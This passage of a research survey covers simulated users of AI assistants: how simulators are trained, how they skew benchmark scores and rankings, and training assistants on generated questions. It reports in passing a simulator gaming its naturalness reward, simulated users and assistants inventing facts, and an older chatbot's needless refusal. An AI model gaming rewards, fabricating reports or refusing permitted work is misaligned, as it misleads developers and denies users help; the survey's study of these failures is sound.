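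A user who leaves out a needed number also lowers the score. In the mathematics problems, where every piece of information was necessary, UserLM-8b mentioned 76.5% of the pieces and GPT-4o mentioned 97.1%. The assistant's success rate was 85% with GPT-4o as the user and 46% with UserLM-8b. In the programming tasks, the two simulators mentioned similar shares, 76.6% and 79.1%, and the success rate fell only from 70% to 63%. Much of the overall drop therefore seems to come from missing information. Real people leave things out too, but someone with a word problem in front of them would usually supply a missing number after getting a wrong answer.

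UserLM-8b also added demands, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands, in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. People do add such demands, but these tasks had fixed answers, so a demand that conflicted with the checker could make a good program fail.

The simulator in this experiment also differed slightly from the one that took the six tests. Its unfiltered messages were not good enough, which the researchers attribute to the model's small size, so they stopped it from opening with "I", "You" or "Here", from repeating itself word for word and from ending conversations. They also discarded messages longer than 25 words because these tended to give away the whole problem. This limit forces the simulated user to reveal its task slowly, whether or not a person would. No real people did the same 65 tasks in the study, so we can't tell which success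 rate is closer to the truth.

Gul and colleagues later confirmed that noise of this kind is a real problem. They found that simulators trained only to imitate users sound natural but often drop parts of the request, which can make a good assistant appear to fail. Their successor, UserLM-2.0, starts from an assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained it on users' messages, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model has whole conversations and receives a score for each. The score is

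quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats a message or starts acting as the assistant, and a quality of 0 cancels the other scores. Coverage is the share of the request's parts that the simulator mentions. A small classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones scores naturalness. When the classifier was fixed, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness score within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so Gul and colleagues retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

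A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the request, ended, avoided the basic faults and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. It also covered 88% of each request on average, more than any other simulator in the comparison, so a simulator can sound like a user without leaving out much of the request.

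The scoring does little to make the simulator's questions depend on the answers. The naturalness classifier is given only the user's messages, because the assistant's replies revealed which conversations were simulated. The simulator also gets its reward for ending the conversation once it has mentioned everything, even if the assistant hasn't provided it.

### Where prompting stops working

A good enough prompt might fix the wording of simulated messages without any training. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tested this in *AutoSim* for people who search by talking to an assistant. Their simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message by default, compared with 12.8 for real searchers. They told the model to write about 12 words and skip the pleasantries, showed it real messages to copy, and had a program revise the prompt over many cycles.

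The program brought the average down to 11.0 words, but 39% of the messages were polite, compared with 12% of the real ones. A classifier could still separate real from simulated messages, with an AUC of 0.88 for the default prompt and at least 0.84 for the alternatives. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random real message as more human than a random simulated one, so 0.5 is chance. With real examples in the prompt, messages were the right length, at 12.3 words, but the AUC was 0.94.

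The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on real messages. In each of four further rounds, the model wrote several versions of a message, and the researchers trained it on the ones that the classifier rated most human, then updated the classifier. The AUC fell to 0.45 after the initial training on real messages and stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 afterwards. Ordinary imitation therefore accounted for the drop, and the later rounds added no improvement that this measure could detect.

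Training changed the kinds of messages the simulator sent as well as their length. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted messages into new requests, refinements, feedback and clarifications. The trained simulator's mix differed from people's by 7 percentage points in total variation distance, compared with 34 to 46 points for the default simulator. The content of its requests was also closer to people's, but still not very close. The top five search results for its queries overlapped with those for the real queries by 17%, compared with 1% for the default simulator.

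Perhaps the most useful result concerns failed searches. On a collection from 2024, the real messages found nothing relevant in 86% of cases when used directly as search queries. The default simulator's queries found something relevant in 57% of those cases, and the trained simulator's in 14%. Cutting the default queries to a realistic length removed only about half of their advantage. Answer-side knowledge could explain part of the rest, as in the query about prions, but the researchers did not trace where the terms came from. Real messages may also fail because they rely on the earlier conversation, for example by referring to "the second one".

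Three people also tried to tell the simulated dialogues from real ones. They were right in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the default simulator but only 4 to 11 of 30 with the trained one. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this to mean that people can't distinguish the trained simulator from a real user. Yet guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so at least one of the three was detecting a difference but mistaking the simulated dialogues for the real ones. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* objects to such tests in general because a simulator that always writes the most typical human message will be judged human more often than real people, who are often untypical. The organisers of the test collection wrote the "real searchers'" messages, so the comparison with real users also needs some caution.

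### Sounding human and deciding like one

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with a clear outcome. Customers of a mobile app talked to merchants' automated agents about services such as health care and cars, and some left their contact details, which the researchers call conversion. For each customer message in the real conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a likely reason and a score from 0 (customer gone) to 5 (contact details given). The simulator learned to write the reason, the score and the message in that order.

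The second stage trained the simulator in conversations with a fixed assistant, rewarding it for ending with the same score as the real customer and for following a similar series of scores. Real and simulated customers may change their minds at different speeds, so the researchers stretched one series to fit the other before comparing them. For example, scores of 2, 3, 5 from a real customer and 2, 2, 3, 5 from a simulated one would match perfectly, though the extra turn would incur a separate penalty.

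A simulator trained only by imitation sounded fairly human but made poor decisions. Ten trained annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation for the same customer profile and had to pick the real one.

| Simulator | Real conversation identified | Simulated customers who convert |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted general-purpose models | over 98% | 5.8–79.7% |
| TRACER, imitation only | 61.8% | 12.2% |
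| TRACER, both stages | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The real conversion rate was 51.2%. After both stages, the simulator also matched the individual customer's outcome 79.2% of the time, compared with 57.6% after imitation alone, so its accuracy is not limited to the overall rate. Imitation trains a model on what people wrote next in real conversations, but in a simulation each message builds on the model's own earlier ones, so small errors can add up. The annotators still marked 27.2% of the full simulator's conversations as too cooperative, only slightly fewer than the 30.4% after imitation alone.

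A customer's outcome is partly predictable from the profile, which included a personality and an initial need that Claude had inferred from the early conversation. To check reactions more directly, three annotators judged how 449 things the assistant said should affect a customer's interest. The simulator matched their judgments for 88.7% of the expected decreases, 81.0% of the increases and 74.2% of the cases with no change. This is some of the best evidence that a trained simulator responds to what the assistant says, although it compares the simulator with annotators' expectations rather than with real customers.

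People also played customers with seven assistants, and the simulator's ranking of the assistants nearly matched theirs (a rank correlation of 0.955). But with every assistant, the simulator converted more often than people did, by 7 to 20 percentage points.

### Letting a base model do the writing

A developer can also avoid the assistant's voice without training, by giving a base model the conversation so far and letting it continue after the label "User:". The persona-mixture researchers compared generated messages with people's messages using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two collections of text overlap. On WildChat, base models scored between 0.86 and 0.97 and assistant versions between 0.46 and 0.87.

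Base models also reveal less in each message than assistant versions do. In one test, the user had a private list of wishes for a day out, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both said they were fine. The assistant version said so too, then asked for recommendations and mentioned COVID and the outdoor seating. Across the test, assistant versions expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with about one for people and base models.

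However, base models sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what the user wanted. Tandem models are meant to prevent this. A base model writes several candidate messages, and an assistant model chooses one. The assistant must copy its choice exactly, so it can't add its own style. On WildChat, tandem models scored about 0.97 on MAUVE. In conversations about booking restaurants and hotels, a tandem model also came closest to matching the order of people's moves, such as giving information after a request.

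The advantage didn't always hold. In the same booking conversations, the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 matched people's moves slightly better than the base versions did. A tandem scored 0.87 on MAUVE with one base model as its writer but only 0.40 with another, which scored 0.71 on its own. All these measures are automatic, and nobody judged whether the messages made sense.

In one published example, a WildChat user asked whether the chatbot was ChatGPT 4 and got an evasive reply. The real user then asked, "What version are you", which directly requests the missing information. The assistant version of a Mistral model asked what the chatbot could do, a fluent question that ignores the missing information. The base version wrote, "How can we make you the me?" A single example can't establish a pattern, but this one shows that text can have the looseness of human writing without containing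 a sensible question.

### Are the questions any better?

These methods reliably improve simulated users' wording, and the better ones also improve how quickly those users reveal their requests and when they leave. There is much less evidence about the questions themselves. The evidence on the first part of the test, whether a question depends on what the asker doesn't know, is encouraging but indirect. UserLM tends not to answer its own questions, and the AutoSim searcher fails in realistic ways. None of these studies traced concepts to their sources, as Ma and colleagues did for search queries.

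One study fairly directly tests the second part, whether the answer changes what the asker does next. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 base models on WildChat and measured whether the models criticised the chatbot where real users had. The researchers also compared ten statistics of the simulated and real text, where 1 means a perfect match.

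| Simulator | Match in text statistics | Criticises when people do (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 0.59 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 0.51 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.51 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.64 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained | 0.75 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained | 0.77 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained | 0.86 | 73.8 |

Training improved the simulated users' text at every model size, but its benefit for timing shrank from 15 points in the smallest model to about 1 in the largest. Among the prompted Gemma models, the larger ones wrote less like users but reacted more like them, presumably because they are better at detecting when a reply has gone wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on timing without training on user messages, though it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to label the real reactions and judge the simulated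 ones.

The same study also tested a simulator that wrote a private assessment of the chatbot's last reply before each message, to make the link between answer and reaction explicit. Each assessment contained a thought, a rating and a note on whether the chatbot had followed the request. This made people's messages slightly easier to predict, lowering the 27B model's perplexity from 3.30 to 3.11, but the model's timing score fell from 73.8 to 69.9 because it became more hesitant to criticise.

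People can also respond to an answer with a follow-up question instead of a complaint. The study counts follow-up questions as neutral, together with changes of subject, so it can't show whether a simulator asks about what an explanation left out. Nobody has tested these methods for that. A test would give a trained simulator the same question with a complete answer and with an incomplete one, then check whether its next question changes as a person's would. Better simulators can be useful even without this test. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants trained with a better simulator outperformed those trained with role-played users.

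### What the logs can't teach

A simulator can learn only the reactions that its data contain. The people in the original WildChat collection reacted to older versions of ChatGPT. In one conversation that Naous, Boutilier and colleagues reproduce, someone wants help building an interface for a web app, and the chatbot replies that, as an AI language model, it has no access to interfaces. The person writes "try something different". Training on such exchanges gives a simulator many examples of how people react to needless refusals, but few of how they react to the long, mostly correct answers that current assistants give.

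Cleaning the data can remove the people a simulator most needs to imitate. Gul and colleagues dropped every conversation with only one user message because they wanted to study longer ones. This and other filters reduced 3.2 million conversations to about 199,000. Chen and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three customer messages. Yet in the WildChat conversations that Ivey and colleagues studied, 62% of people left after the first reply.

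The logs also contain little about individuals. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address and a country, so a model trained on it learns to imitate a general audience. Naous and colleagues suggest training later versions for particular groups, such as people writing in a second language. That would help with wording, but even a detailed group description or a user intent doesn't include what one person knew before asking a question.

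## What happens when simulated users replace people in evaluation?

A test of how well a chatbot holds a conversation can't follow a fixed script, because the user's next message depends on the chatbot's reply. So developers often have a model play the user. The faults of simulated users matter for evaluation only if they change the results, for example by making a chatbot look more successful than it is or by causing the wrong one to rank first.

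### Who writes the follow-up question

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,620 problems for assistants that can use online tools, such as a basketball database or a time-zone converter. Each conversation contains three requests. GPT-4o-mini wrote the opening requests in advance, with details deliberately left out. In one, the user has heard about a big game and asks when it is, without saying that they mean the Los Angeles Lakers, a basketball team, and are thinking of October. The simulated user has these details and reveals them if the assistant asks.

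Qwen3-32B plays the user and writes two follow-up requests. Its prompt first describes the model as an AI assistant, then instructs it to write the user's next message. The message should be "what a curious, thoughtful user might naturally ask next" and must not attribute to the assistant anything the assistant didn't say. It must also be answerable with a single operation from the assistant's tools, which the prompt lists.

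Real users don't see a list of the assistant's tools. Someone who has just learned when the Lakers play might want to know what tickets cost, but the simulator has to avoid that question if no tool covers prices. Its questions therefore depend partly on what the assistant can do, although they should depend on what the user doesn't know. The simulated user must also make two more requests even when satisfied, whereas most people in the WildChat conversations that Ivey and colleagues studied left after the first reply. These rules are reasonable for a test of tool use, but they make the follow-ups read like questions written to test the assistant.

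Before the assistant sees a message, the same model checks it for eleven faults, such as repeating an earlier request or asking for something the assistant has already provided, and rewrites it if necessary. In a separate set of 1,272 messages written without this check, the checker flagged 42.7%. Human judges preferred the rewritten version in 63.3% of 120 pairs. The preference was strongest where the original did not respond to the assistant's last message or move the conversation forward.

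Some faults still get through. When one assistant failed to find the Lakers' schedule, the simulated user claimed to have checked the team's website and found a home game on October 28 against the Sacramento Kings, which nothing in the conversation had mentioned. Another assistant made up a schedule, and the simulated user believed it, asked when one of the games would start, and eventually asked about vegetarian food at a fan event. A person might have been fooled too, but these faults meant that the assistants in the comparison faced different follow-up questions, some about details that another model had invented.

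The best of the nine assistants, Claude Opus 4.8, fulfilled 69.6% of individual requests but fulfilled all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. Every assistant did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request. Assistants may lose track as a conversation goes on, but the design of the test could also have contributed to the drop. The model that judged success could not see what the tools had returned for earlier requests, and in at least one case it called an assistant's figures invented when they had come from an earlier result. The opening requests and the follow-ups also came from different models with different instructions.

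### The same agent with people and with simulators

Researchers can measure the effect of the simulated user only if they keep the tasks and the assistant fixed. Two teams did this with τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A simulated customer is instructed to do something, such as return an air purifier, and an agent handles the request using a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received any required information.

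*Lost in Simulation* reports how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded on the 115 shop tasks when only the model playing the customer changed. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between two tests could mistake the nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

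Results can also depend on the simulated user's personality. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models work out what someone wants from a software project. It used three types of simulated user, based on real conversations between developers and coding agents, and the models' performance varied substantially between types. Expert users gave the necessary information in a short exchange, while vague users kept answering but revealed little.

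To compare simulators with people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people did each task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulators in all and compared their behaviour with people's on four dimensions:

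| Dimension | Example of a measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Email addresses, order numbers and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

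In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human customer typed only those, and when the agent later asked which order it was, replied "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and the refund method together, and finished in three turns. Zhou and colleagues argue that such cooperation gives agents an "easy mode", because much of the difficulty of customer service is handling incomplete information.

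The clarification dimension comes closest to measuring whether users seek information, but it relies on matching phrases such as "what do you mean?" and "I think", so it can't show whether a customer needed the answer. The error dimension has a similar weakness, because it counts changes of strategy anywhere in the conversation, not only after the agent makes a mistake.

How humanlike a simulator sounded also did not reliably predict whether it would produce the same outcomes as people. GPT-4o was one of the least humanlike simulators in style in the main comparison, yet the agent's success rates with it were the closest to those with people. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, it became less polite and put less of its information in its first messages, as people do. But the agent's success rates with it moved further from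 those with people.

All four simulators that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The drop in GPT-4o's score when UserLM played the user therefore doesn't necessarily make that score more realistic.

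Even with real people as customers, τ-bench's scores often differ from the customers' own judgments. After each conversation, people said whether the agent had completed the task. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes.

### Whose results does a simulator predict?

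Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the human part of *Lost in Simulation*, people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four shop tasks from a set of 18. The researchers chose the tasks by running each candidate five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They took three tasks that never succeeded, three that succeeded once, and so on up to three that succeeded all five times, so the simulated success rate across the set is 50% by design.

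With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, fairly close to that 50%. To capture the errors that the average hides, the researchers calculated

calibration error = w₁|p₁ − s₁| + … + w₆|p₆ − s₆|

where p is the success rate with people at one of the six levels of difficulty, s is the rate with the simulator, and w is the share of human conversations at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks that always failed with the simulator, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those that had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

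The way the researchers chose the tasks explains part of this error. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks probably had a success rate above zero. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look easier than they are. It doesn't explain the gap at 60%, but that gap could be due to chance because each level contained only three tasks.

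Random variation also inflates this measure because the formula counts errors in either direction as positive. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the calibration error was 8.1 points between different groups of people and 9.6 points between people and the best simulator, GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore predicted how the agent would do with people nearly as well as another group of people did.

The error in *Lost in Simulation* varied with who was using the agent. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

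| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

Each group had about 40 people, so the differences between countries could be due to chance. The difference between the two American dialects is more reliable. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for education and experience with AI. The simulated figure of 50% nearly matches the first group's average, but a developer relying on it would have overestimated the agent's success with the second group by about 11 points.

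The simulated customers asked questions about twice as often as people overall, and more than four times as often as Nigerian participants, who asked questions in 4.3% of their turns. No single rate of asking questions would therefore match every group.

The researchers also looked at who was at fault in 45 simulated and 45 human conversations in which the task failed. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the fault was usually the user's. A developer who studies simulated failures will therefore see more of the agent's own mistakes, but fewer of the misunderstandings that a better agent might have prevented. Some of those misunderstandings may come from the experiment, though, since someone who had really bought the air purifier would have a better idea of which order it was in.

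### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

A developer who wants to tell customers how often an assistant succeeds needs an accurate score. One who is choosing between assistants needs only the right order. Suppose people and two simulators try three assistants, with these success rates:

| Assistant | People | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks when details are missing | 60% | 75% | 61% |
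| B: guesses when details are missing | 55% | 70% | 64% |
| C: often uses its tools wrongly | 40% | 55% | 42% |

Simulator X's scores are off by 15 points every time, but it ranks the assistants correctly. Simulator Y's scores are off by only 4 points on average, yet it ranks B ahead of A. This could happen if Y gives all its details at the start, so B rarely has to guess and A gets no credit for asking. Someone choosing an assistant should prefer X despite its larger errors.

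Kendall's tau, τ, measures agreement between two rankings. It compares every pair of items and calculates

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Simulator X has a τ of 1. Simulator Y puts two of the three pairs in the right order, so its τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

People used only one agent in each of the two τ-bench studies, so the studies provide evidence about scores but can't show whether simulators produce wrong rankings. The best evidence on rankings comes from experiments in which people and simulators use several assistants. In the TRACER study of customers contacting merchants, the trained simulator ranked seven assistants almost as people did but left its contact details with each one more often than people did, so it behaved much like simulator X.

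*PRISM-X* reports a larger test with ordinary conversations, in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. They ranked the version trained on their own earlier ratings first, then the one trained on everyone's ratings, the unmodified model, and the one with a description of the user in its prompt. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile that included the person's own account of their values. It held its own conversations with the four versions and produced the same overall ranking.

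When GPT-4o instead read the participants' real conversations and ranked those, it swapped the top two versions. That error matters little, since people's rankings didn't clearly separate the two. GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individual preferences. After its own conversations, it named a participant's favourite 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reading the real conversations raised this to 40.1%. For comparison, the version a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

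The simulated users ranked the assistants correctly, even though they discussed different topics from the real users. One likely reason is that GPT-4o and people had a similar preference for longer answers, and the two most popular versions wrote the longest. That preference wouldn't help in comparing how well assistants handle a confused follow-up question. Ranking four assistants is also an easy test, since a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order exactly right.

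### Generated queries in search tests

Researchers have long compared search engine rankings using test collections, which consist of documents, queries, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Each system searches the same documents with the same queries, and the judgements determine its score. Language models can now write the queries, the judgements, or both.

*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports that all types of search system scored higher on queries written by GPT-4 and an older model, T5, than on real ones. Systems built on the language models that wrote the queries gained little or no extra advantage, though such favouritism had been a serious worry. The results are therefore more like those of simulator X, inflated without obvious favouritism.

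One plausible reason is that generated queries are easier to search with. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that they are longer than real queries. In the AutoSim experiments, an untrained simulator's queries often succeeded when real searchers' messages found nothing. Answer-side concepts seem to be a small part of the explanation, since Ma and colleagues found that they accounted for less than 2% of the variation in retrieval scores.

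*SynDL* (2024) ranks the same systems on an established collection with human judgements and on a largely synthetic one, using a score based on the top ten results. It reports a τ of 0.857 between the two rankings. If no systems are tied, about 93% of pairs are in the same order in both, calculated as (1 + τ) ÷ 2. However, a language model also wrote the relevance judgements, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the queries. The 7% of pairs that change order may also be the ones a developer cares about, because systems with similar scores are the most likely to swap places.

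Even a perfect ranking on these queries could be misleading, because test collections usually have one query for each thing a person might want to know. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) cites research in which differences between people's queries for the same need affected results more than the choice of ranking model did. A system that is best for one clear query may not be best for the muddled versions other people type.

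Models can write these variants too, but they reproduce human ones only to a limited extent. Still, the generated variants retrieve a similar pool of documents, so they may be good enough for choosing which documents assessors should judge, even if they aren't realistic enough to measure how well a system serves its users. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) describes a more pessimistic approach to evaluation, in which a model imitates searchers from different demographic groups so that systems must handle queries of varying quality.

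### When the customer can walk away

Participants in the τ-bench studies had been told what to want, unlike the matchmaking customers in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, whose payment records show what they decided. Besides comparing buyers with non-buyers, Liang Chen examined what the sales agent had done just before each message. This table shows how often the customer then seemed to be weighing up the purchase:

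| Agent's last move | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pitched the service | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Pushed for a sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Answered an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Reassured the customer | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| Built rapport | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |

Chen concludes that simulated customers respond well to pressure that real customers ignore or resist. The simulated customers did overreact to pitches, but the six moves are in the same order in both columns, so a developer could still have used the simulator to learn which move most often precedes interest. The error is in the size of the differences. Pitching beats answering an objection by 19 points with real customers and by 32 with simulated ones.

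The size of the gain in interest matters when a tactic also risks driving customers away. After a push for a sale, 18.9% of real customers' messages expressed resistance, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. The simulator exaggerates the benefit and understates the risk, so a developer who relied on it to weigh the two would push too often. The experiment replayed single moments from real conversations, so it doesn't show how many simulated customers would eventually have paid. Among the customers who never paid, 4.3% of both real and simulated messages seemed close to a purchase.

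### What simulated users are good for

Human testing is slow and expensive. PRISM-X paid its participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 for 530 people before any other costs. A developer would have to pay again to test each new version of the assistant. Running Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators once through 165 tasks produces 5,115 conversations, about ten times as many as their human participants completed.

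Simulated users are also easier to hold constant. A developer can change one line of an assistant's instructions and repeat every task with the same simulated customers, whereas human participants remember the task or have to be replaced. The conversations still vary, because simulators usually choose their words partly at random. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent's success rate typically varied by 1 to 4 points between runs with the same simulator, so a two-point gain in one run is weak evidence that a change helped.

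Simulated users are most useful for finding faults early, which often doesn't require a realistic user. In 56.1% of its ToolTurns conversations, the assistant GPT-OSS-120B sent answers as ordinary messages when it should have used the command that marks a request as finished. A developer can fix such a fault without knowing how often real users would trigger it. An assistant that struggles with a cooperative user who supplies every detail is also unlikely to be ready for the public, although real people's success on τ-bench's "impossible" tasks shows there are exceptions.

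Passing such a test is much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and rapid experiments, but not as the only basis for claims about real users.

### What each use would have to check

How closely a simulator must match people depends on what a developer wants to learn:

| Purpose | What has to be right | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | The user's messages are possible ones | Read the failed conversations |
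| Choosing between assistants | The order of the assistants | Have people use all of them on a sample of tasks |
| Predicting a success rate | The score at each level of difficulty and for each group of users | Test with people from those groups |
| Testing how an assistant handles questions or objections | How users react to different replies | Compare people's and simulators' reactions to good and bad replies |
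| Measuring satisfaction | The ratings | Compare them with ratings by the people who had the conversations |

The last two purposes are the most demanding. A simulator without response match would ask no more follow-up questions after a bad explanation than after a good one, so the bad explanation would go unnoticed. In tests of sycophancy, if the simulator pushes back mainly when the assistant is wrong, an assistant that gives in will seem to have good judgement. As for satisfaction, when GPT-5.1 filled in the survey that Zhou and colleagues' participants had completed, it rated the agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale.

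To check a ranking, Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard ones. How small it can be depends on how close the assistants are. If each succeeds about a proportion p of the time, and different people test each one on different tasks, the number of conversations needed per assistant for a difference of d to exceed the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

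n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ d)²

With a success rate of 60%, confirming a 10-point difference takes about 184 conversations per assistant, and confirming a 5-point difference takes about 740. Fewer are needed if every assistant gets the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. But a few dozen human conversations can confirm only large differences. The human check should also use conversations that weren't used to improve the simulator.

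Researchers can also test a simulator on assistants whose ranking they already know. Kruff and colleagues describe this method for search, where the "testers" are a set of systems with an expected pattern of performance. A simulator passes if it reproduces that pattern. This is cheaper than a new human study. But it works best when the known differences resemble the ones the developer wants to measure, because a simulator that can distinguish a good search engine from a terrible one may still fail to distinguish two good ones.

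Asking another model whether simulated users seem realistic is a poor way to test whether they behave like real people. When Gholami and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score conversations for realism, their simulated users scored 0.77 and human-written conversations scored 0.58. The human-written conversations were often shorter and came from a different benchmark with a different assistant and tools, which explains some of the gap. Even so, a developer who trusted these scores would conclude that the simulated users were more realistic than the real ones.

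## What happens when assistants are trained on simulated users' questions?

If developers train an assistant on a simulator's questions, the simulator's faults can affect how the assistant treats real people. If they use an unrealistic simulator only for testing, it gives them a misleading score but doesn't change the assistant.

Developers train assistants on simulated users' questions in two ways. Some have a model write a fixed dataset of questions and answers, then train the assistant to imitate the answers. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the assistant talks to a user simulator, another model scores the conversation, and training makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. A simulator can respond to the assistant's latest reply, while the questions in a fixed dataset stay the same as the assistant learns.

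### Datasets of generated questions

Self-Instruct (2023) gave a model a small set of human-written instructions, had it write more like them, and filtered out the poor ones. The Alpaca project built on this method to produce about 52,000 examples. UltraChat's nearly 1.5 million conversations came from models talking to each other. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that datasets grown from a few examples often inherit those examples' limited variety.

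Magpie, a later method, needs no examples. It gives an assistant model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a message to follow it. These messages don't come from a real situation or a need to find something out, yet training on Magpie's data gave better results than training on other public datasets. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether human questions were still useful. They took 453,889 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, and had open models write new answers. They then trained base models on the resulting data and scored them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks replies to 80 multi-turn tasks from 1 to 10.

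In two comparisons, the human and generated datasets had the same number of examples and the same model had written the answers. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training:

| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Human messages | Generated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Human messages did better by 0.6 to 0.7 points. The researchers had picked the examples with the highest-rated answers from a larger pool, which may have helped. The two sets could also differ in topic and difficulty, so the result doesn't show what made the human messages more useful.

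The quality of the answers mattered more than who wrote the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored only about 4.1 when it was trained on the human messages with their original answers, which came from 2023 chatbots. It scored 6.82 when it was trained on Llama 3.1 405B's answers to the full set.

One of the four base models, OLMo 2, scored higher overall when trained on Magpie's data (6.85) than on human messages (6.49). Training on human messages gave it better first replies but much worse second replies, which scored 5.39 compared with 6.50 for Magpie. The human dataset contained only opening messages, while this version of Magpie also included follow-ups, so training on generated follow-up questions may be better than training on none.

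Human messages may help because they are more varied, but the direct evidence of that variety comes from other kinds of text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports diversity scores of 89 for human responses and 80 for generated ones, although the generated responses were three times as long. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports so many near-duplicates in generated text that, for two grammar tasks, its researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much as they kept.

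Variety alone isn't enough, though, since a varied dataset can still lack the questions people ask. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), more diverse generated data gave better results in question answering and story completion, but training on generated data could still be worse than training on less diverse real data.

### Assistants that differ only in their training partner

The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Joseph Suh, Ayush Raj, Minwoo Kang and Serina Chang (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different user simulators and kept everything else the same. All the simulators in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

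- a role-played simulator that wrote the whole user side from a user intent
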